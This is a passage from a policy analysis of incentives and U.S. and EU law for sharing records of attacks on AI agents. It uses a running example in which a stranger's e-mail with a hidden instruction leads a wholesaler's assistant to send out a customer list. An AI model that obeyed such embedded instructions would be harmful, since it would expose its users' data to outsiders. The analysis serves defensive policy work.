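Very few participants contributed anything. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (DHS OIG, 2020) counted 2 contributors among 188 participants in 2017 and 9 among 252 in 2018. The volume of shared items therefore depended on a few sources. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part, and it recovered in 2024 because a private security platform joined and supplied 89% of the collection open to everyone.

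The free-rider models predict this, but AIS was also a poor service. Of 17 participants who spoke to the auditors for the 2020 report, 11 said the indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. The program had no dedicated staff in 2017 and 2018, and by 2018 its manager was giving it a fifth of her time. Some participants couldn't get their file formats to work. According to a later audit reported by The Record, participation dropped partly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. Companies may have left because they got little out of AIS, whether or not they wanted to help others.

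The two explanations reinforce each other. The auditors considered the shortage of contributors the main obstacle to better information, and poor information gives a company little reason to stay. But the shortage was already severe while membership was growing quickly, so the later decline in membership can't be its only cause.

Other channels did better. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews of seven federal departments and offices, concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024. Agencies also exchanged information by e-mail, on websites and in meetings, and the Treasury started a feed for financial institutions. But the reviewers mainly checked whether the government followed the law, so their conclusion is weak evidence of how much private companies contributed.

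Evidence on who contributes within ISACs is limited and old. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

ISAC leaders still describe persuasion as a large part of their work. At a panel covered by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Denise Anderson, who heads the health sector's ISAC, said that in the early days of the financial ISAC, banks were reluctant to put their names to reports, which discouraged others from sharing. Members shared more once sharing became easier and they could see who was doing it. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC warned that members would lose trust if automation filled the exchange with poor material.

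Anderson also described how, in 2012, hackers linked to Iran attacked a small Midwestern bank because it had the same name as a large one. Other members of the financial center sent staff to help it restart, which a simple free-rider model wouldn't predict. Companies that know each other sometimes do more than their immediate interest requires, though sending help after an attack doesn't expose the helper's own secrets.

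The Open Secure AI Alliance is counting on this kind of goodwill for SAFE. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies "want to share". That may be how they feel about joining, but AIS also attracted members easily in its early years. If SAFE's 120 members contributed at AIS's 2018 rate, about four would send anything. SAFE should do better than that because it would oblige its members to report, which AIS didn't. Banks and utilities don't seem to think goodwill is enough. They have asked Congress to extend the liability protections, which are due to lapse on December 11, 2026, through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

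### Ways to get more companies to contribute

An exchange could send records only to members that contribute. In the game with forty developers, a member that withheld would then gain nothing instead of $39,000, so all would share. AIS, by contrast, gave its public collection to anyone who signed the terms of use. Its history shows how badly open access can work, but not that a stricter rule would work better.

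Under the stricter rule, members could meet a quota with junk, and AIS already had plenty of indicators that nobody could use. A company that hasn't had an attack would also have nothing to send. Shutting it out would leave it exposed without saving anyone money, because another copy of a record costs almost nothing. The exchange could instead send new records to contributors at once and to everyone else a week later. When an attack spreads within a day, a week's delay is a strong incentive to contribute, but it is also a real loss of protection for the companies that have to wait.

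Having one party contribute on behalf of many companies may help more. The platform that revived AIS in 2024 passes on indicators as its customers supply them. The maker of the wholesaler's assistant could do the same, with its customers' consent, and prepare every export with the same software. It also has a better reason to contribute than any one customer, because a record from the wholesaler can protect all the maker's other customers. It doesn't have that reason to protect its competitors' customers, so it might keep the records to itself.

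Anonymous submission removes the embarrassment of admitting a breach. CISA needs a company's consent before it tells other federal bodies who sent an indicator through AIS, yet few companies contributed. Anderson's account of the banks suggests that hiding names can discourage others from contributing. An exchange could keep the source of each record secret but publish a yearly list of the members that contributed. Members would then see that others were taking part without learning whose assistant had leaked a customer list.

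A neutral host would reassure companies that don't want to send their failures to a competitor, but it can still leak what they share. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two cases from 2003 involving CERT, the coordination center for software flaws. A security company cut ties with CERT after accusing it of passing the company's findings to third parties, and a hacker intercepted and published CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product. AIS had a host with no commercial interest and still lost most of its members. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, companies share more when a common body sets the level of sharing to maximize their joint profits, so the host's power to set rules may matter more than its neutrality.

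Gordon and colleagues propose that the exchange charge each member for the losses other members suffer. It would also pay each member a fixed sum equal to the losses those other members could expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Each member would then care about the others' losses as much as its own. In theory the payments balance out on average, but the exchange would have to verify every loss and know how each company's spending affects its risk. Members would also have to agree to pay for attacks on others, as the wholesaler would if somebody robbed the hospital.

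An insurer could do something similar more easily because it already pays for the losses of many companies. If it covered fifteen of the other developers in the game, the wholesaler's record would save it $15,000 in claims. It could cut the wholesaler's premium by $10,000 to cover the wholesaler's cost and still save $5,000. Gordon and colleagues mention subsidized insurance as a possible incentive but offer no evidence that it works. They also warn that badly designed rewards could encourage breaches.

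Large customers could make contributing a condition of purchase. If hospitals bought only assistants whose makers took part in an exchange, sharing would bring in sales, much as Gal-Or and Ghose assume. The Pentagon has more power over its suppliers than any hospital, but it has kept its sharing program for defense contractors voluntary. *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) reported that the program was looking for more members in May 2026 after a pause in admissions. The Pentagon's decision to keep the program voluntary doesn't show that a purchasing condition would fail.

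Governments can also require reports. In October 2015, the White House budget office told federal agencies to set up automated sharing with the Department of Homeland Security within a year, and a second memorandum followed in January 2016. In 2018, AIS had 33 federal participants, but only nine participants of any kind, federal or otherwise, contributed. Without enforcement, the instruction evidently achieved little. The United States is preparing a binding rule for critical infrastructure, but *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that important details were still uncertain in September.

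Even a binding duty to report works best for events that outsiders can discover. If the wholesaler hides the theft of its customer list, the customers may find out when the thief writes to them, and a regulator can then ask why nobody reported it. If a mail filter had stopped the message in step 8, nobody outside the company would know. A duty to report near misses is therefore very hard to enforce, so an exchange that wants those traces will have to make reporting them easy or worthwhile.

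## What the law protects and what it leaves exposed

Companies are more willing to report an attack if they can't be sued for reporting it. In the United States, their main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share certain information about attacks with each other and with the government, and blocks lawsuits over that sharing. As of December 5, 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire in six days. It covers the stranger's e-mail to the wholesaler well, but much of the rest of the trace is poorly covered.

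### A law that keeps running out

Congress passed the Act for a ten-year term and has since extended it only for short periods (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025; Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, 2026; DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

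| Period | Status at the time |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 11, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force |
| January 31 to February 2, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to December 11, 2026 | In force, after an extension to September 30 and a second one to December 11 |

If the Act expires, it will still apply to anything a company did while it was in force, under the sunset clause in the same part of the law as the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*. The wholesaler would therefore stay protected for sharing the stranger's message on December 10, but would have no protection under the Act for sharing it on December 12 unless Congress had acted by then.

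A longer renewal has support in both parties. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act by ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, wants Congress to add limits on how the government may pressure social media companies to remove speech. That dispute is unrelated to attack data, but it has blocked a long-term extension for more than a year.

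### What counts as a threat indicator

The Act protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a "cyber threat indicator" is information "necessary to describe or identify" such things as a method of defeating a security control, a vulnerability or the harm an incident caused. A "defensive measure" is a technique, signature or similar means of detecting or stopping a threat. A NOVA rule for the stranger's hidden instruction would be one example.

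The word "necessary" matters most for traces. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) uses the example of a phishing e-mail, which closely resembles the message in step 5. The sender's address, subject line and content typically qualify as necessary, but the recipients' names usually don't. A company that has lost engineering files may describe the types of files. These examples suggest the following division for the invoice run.

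| Part of the trace | Probably an indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's address and message (step 5) | Yes | They are the attack |
| The assistant's reasoning (step 6) | Yes, without the clerk's name | It shows how the attack worked |
| The standing instructions (step 1) | In part | The lack of any limit on recipients describes a weakness, but the approval limit for invoices doesn't |
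| The clerk's name (steps 2 and 10) | Usually no | "A clerk in accounts" would do |
| The access token (step 3) | No | A label would do |
| The supplier's prices and the invoice (steps 4 and 9) | No | Nobody needs them to understand the theft |
| The customer list (steps 7 and 8) | No | "A customer list" describes the harm |

SAFE's supporters could reply that the whole trace is necessary because nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter. The guidance partly supports them, since it allows "contextual information", such as how a system ran before the attack or examples of normal behavior alongside the abnormal. But it cites a Senate committee report under which the definition covers attackers' techniques and malware, not the sensitive personal and business information in the victim's network. A court that followed this report would probably protect the export the wholesaler could make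 from comparison facts, but not the raw trace.

The Act doesn't mention AI, and some of its wording fits agents awkwardly. One category covers methods of tricking "a user with legitimate access" into helping an attacker. Congress evidently had people in mind, and it's unclear whether an assistant counts as a user. This probably matters little for the stranger's message, because the broader category of methods for defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability should cover it too.

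The gap is wider for some of what the largest AI developers share. The Act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Jailbreaking a chatbot may fall under that exclusion, and so may using a consumer account to copy a model. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, said the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add this kind of copying, known as a distillation attack.

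### What the company has to remove

Before sharing an indicator, a company has to review it for personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, or run software configured to remove such information. The duty covers only information the company knows at the time to be about a specific person. The re-identification experiments suggest that a much stricter standard is needed. A remark about the only hotel that buys porcelain could reveal a customer, but the Act wouldn't require the wholesaler to remove it unless the wholesaler realized that.

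The wholesaler knows that the 212 names on its list belong to customers. If it sends the raw trace anyway, it loses the Act's protections, including the one against liability, according to the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice. A company that runs a reasonable detector and misses a name it didn't know about would probably keep those protections, which is fair to the company but doesn't protect the person named.

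The Act's privacy rule is weakest for shared detectors. It expressly requires companies to remove personal information from indicators but not from defensive measures, although the two departments encourage companies to treat both alike. The drafters in 2015 were presumably thinking of defensive measures such as firewall rules, which rarely contain anyone's data. But a jointly trained detector may leak some of its training data, even though joint training was meant to keep each company's traces on its own systems.

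### What the protections cover

Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over sharing that complies with the Act, including sharing between companies or with an ISAC. This matters for e-mail because passing on the contents of messages could otherwise lead to claims under wiretapping and communications privacy laws, according to Mondaq's *CISA 2015 Congress Faces Sept 30 Deadline to Reauthorize Vital Cybersecurity Law*. The Act also overrides state privacy laws that would restrict the sharing.

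Several other protections apply only to material that reaches the government.

| Protection | Shared with a company or private exchange | Shared with the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits over the sharing | Yes | Yes, through approved channels |
| No loss of legal privilege | No | Yes |
| No use by regulators in enforcement against lawful activities | No | Yes |
| No release under public-records laws | Doesn't arise | Yes |

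The approved channels are mainly the Department of Homeland Security's sharing system and a company's own federal regulator. SAFE would admit government agencies as observers. If it let federal observers read members' reports, it might be sharing with the government outside these channels and lose its own immunity. The members would keep theirs if the departments' advice on ISACs also applies to SAFE.

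Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes fear. The Act exempts companies that exchange indicators or help each other prevent, investigate or limit an attack. If the Act lapsed, there would still be the position the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have held since 2014, that properly designed sharing of threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But the exemption doesn't cover exchanges of price information or customer lists. The wholesaler's raw trace contains both, so sending it to a body that includes other tile wholesalers would be close to the kind of exchange antitrust law exists to prevent, whatever the sender's motive.

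The Act creates no duty to share information or act on a warning, so the hospital takes on no new legal obligation under it by accepting the wholesaler's indicator. It also doesn't authorize federal agencies to withhold indicators from companies that don't contribute, or to make contributing a condition of a federal contract. A private exchange could still reserve new records for contributors, but a government-run AI-ISAC would need some other legal basis to do so.

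### The exposure from a full record

The 212 customers can still sue over the theft even if a law bars lawsuits over the sharing. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. TinyFish notes that SAFE's draft leaves regulators and affected parties with their legal rights, so the customers' lawyers could request the records that members preserve for the exchange.

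SAFE wouldn't create all of this risk. A company that deletes its logs when it expects a lawsuit can face penalties for destroying evidence, so the wholesaler should probably keep the trace anyway. But SAFE would add to what the lawyers can find. The wholesaler would have to write an account within four business days, before it knows what happened, and might later have to explain errors in that account in court. A third party would also hold a copy of the records, which the lawyers could try to get. And if the wholesaler's own lawyers had investigated the theft in confidence, giving their findings to a private exchange could end that confidentiality, since the Act preserves legal privilege only for indicators given to the government.

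Regulators have a similar advantage because the ban on using shared indicators in enforcement wouldn't apply to a report that goes only to SAFE. An agency investigating the theft could also demand the original trace from the wholesaler, since sharing a copy doesn't make the original secret.

Customer contracts, including terms of service, remain in force under the Act, but it also requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over compliant sharing. So if the supplier's contract requires the wholesaler to keep prices secret, a lawyer could argue either way about an indicator that included them. The Act doesn't protect the release of those prices in a raw trace, because there they aren't part of an indicator. Companies can avoid the argument by getting permission in advance. Some contracts already include terms on sharing security information, and Mondaq's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing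 Law Creates Confusion* advises companies to review those that rely on the Act.

### Whether goodwill can replace a safe harbor

The 2015 Act would protect SAFE's members for the indicators they exchange, at least until December 11, but not for the rest of a full record. SAFE itself offers no legal protection. TinyFish slightly overstates the problem when it objects that companies will protect themselves by reporting little because SAFE lacks a "legal safe harbor of any kind".

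SAFE's backers reply that companies want to share, as NVIDIA's Julien Soriano put it. There is some evidence that legal protection matters less than lawyers tend to assume. After a year of lapses and short extensions of the Act, Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that companies might share less if the Act expired, and that the market for outside security services might even collapse. The government's free exchange, AIS, also shows that protection isn't enough, since in 2018 it had all the Act's protections but only nine contributors.

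But Daniel also thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share, and those are the organizations SAFE has to persuade. The lapses were also a weak test, because the longest lasted six weeks and companies could expect Congress to renew the law. More importantly, this evidence is about indicators. A company risks little by passing on a hostile address, whereas a full trace may show that the company ignored a warning or gave its assistant access it didn't need. Goodwill may well be enough to get companies to share the stranger's message, but I don't expect it to persuade many of them to submit complete records of incidents that could lead to a lawsuit.

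### Closed meetings with the government

Companies also discuss threats with officials in person. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave these meetings a legal framework. Federal advisory groups must normally open their meetings and records to the public. The Department of Homeland Security exempted CIPAC from this requirement under the Homeland Security Act so that companies could discuss their weaknesses in private. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025, and ANCHOR-CI is its successor.

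An exemption from open-meeting rules keeps a conversation private, but it doesn't give participants immunity from lawsuits, because a department can't take away customers' right to sue by publishing a notice. If the wholesaler described the theft at an ANCHOR-CI meeting, its protection from lawsuits would still come from the 2015 Act, which would cover only the parts of its account that count as indicators.

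### When a pseudonymized trace is personal data in Europe

The American Act doesn't override European law. If the wholesaler were in Rotterdam, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply to any personal data in its trace, including the clerk's name and the details of customers who are individuals. Data count as personal if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

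Under EU law, whether data are still personal after names are replaced with codes can depend on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had replaced the names with codes before passing the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that such data remain personal for the agency, which can link the codes to names, but may not be personal for a recipient that has no reasonable way to do so.

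The same export could therefore be personal data for the wholesaler and a competitor that knows its customers, but not for a distant hospital. Its status may also change over time. Lermen and colleagues' AI agent identified forum users for a few dollars each, which makes it harder to argue that identification takes unreasonable effort.

The Court also held that when the agency collected people's comments, it should have told them that Deloitte might receive them, whether or not the comments would count as personal data once Deloitte had them. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR's rules are very similar. The wholesaler should therefore list an incident exchange as a possible recipient in its privacy notice before any attack happens.

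The company also needs a legal basis for sharing personal data. Consent is impractical, because any of the 212 customers could refuse or later withdraw it. The most plausible basis is the company's legitimate interests, and the GDPR's preamble recognizes network security as one. But the sharing must be necessary, and customers' interests must not outweigh the company's. If the stranger's message and a few comparison facts would warn others just as well, sending the customer list isn't necessary. A hospital sharing patients' health data would also have to meet a stricter condition.

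The assistant's maker usually can't decide this alone. If it handles the data on the wholesaler's behalf, it has to follow the wholesaler's instructions. A maker that wants to contribute traces for all its customers should therefore write permission to do so into their contracts.

Sending personal data to an American exchange may trigger the EU's rules on transferring data abroad. The wholesaler could rely on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023 if the recipient is certified under it. Otherwise, it could use the European Commission's standard contractual clauses and check that the data would be adequately protected in practice. *EDPS v SRB* was about the duty to inform people and left open whether the transfer rules apply when data are personal only for the sender, so a cautious exporter would follow them.

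The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires member states to let companies voluntarily share indicators, attack techniques and information about near misses. But it doesn't give those companies the broad immunity from lawsuits that the American Act does.

### Reports that companies must make

Some laws require companies to report incidents to an authority, whether or not they share information with peers. Under the EU AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruptions of critical infrastructure, generally within 15 days. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15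 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The theft at the wholesaler would probably trigger neither law, but it could trigger data breach laws, including the GDPR's duty to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. Those reports concern the people affected and needn't include the payload, so a hospital that uses a similar assistant would learn nothing from them. Conversely, the two American departments warn that submitting an indicator through AIS typically doesn't satisfy a federal duty to report an incident, because AIS's standard fields leave out details that regulators want.

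### The changes each approach would need

Pooling full records would require the most new law. Congress could adapt the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals send analyses of medical errors to special organizations and keeps those analyses from most plaintiffs, while the original medical records stay available. A similar law for agents could protect the report to the exchange and the analysts' findings, while the 212 customers could still obtain the original trace from the wholesaler. As in aviation, the law would also have to limit regulators' use of the reports and require an independent body to hold them. It would need to require companies to remove customers' data before sharing records, because otherwise it would protect only the companies.

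Exchanging indicators mainly requires Congress to keep the 2015 Act in force. Daniel favors extending it unchanged for a few years, which would give lawmakers time to update the definitions. The new definitions could make clear that tricking a software agent counts the same as tricking a person, and that an indicator can include the text used to trick the agent. European regulators could help by publishing an example of a cleaned trace they would accept.

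Sharing only lessons needs almost no change to the law, since advice such as requiring approval for new addresses contains nobody's data. But regulators would need to explain when fingerprints and jointly trained detectors count as personal data, and Congress could extend the duty to remove personal information so that it also covers defensive measures.
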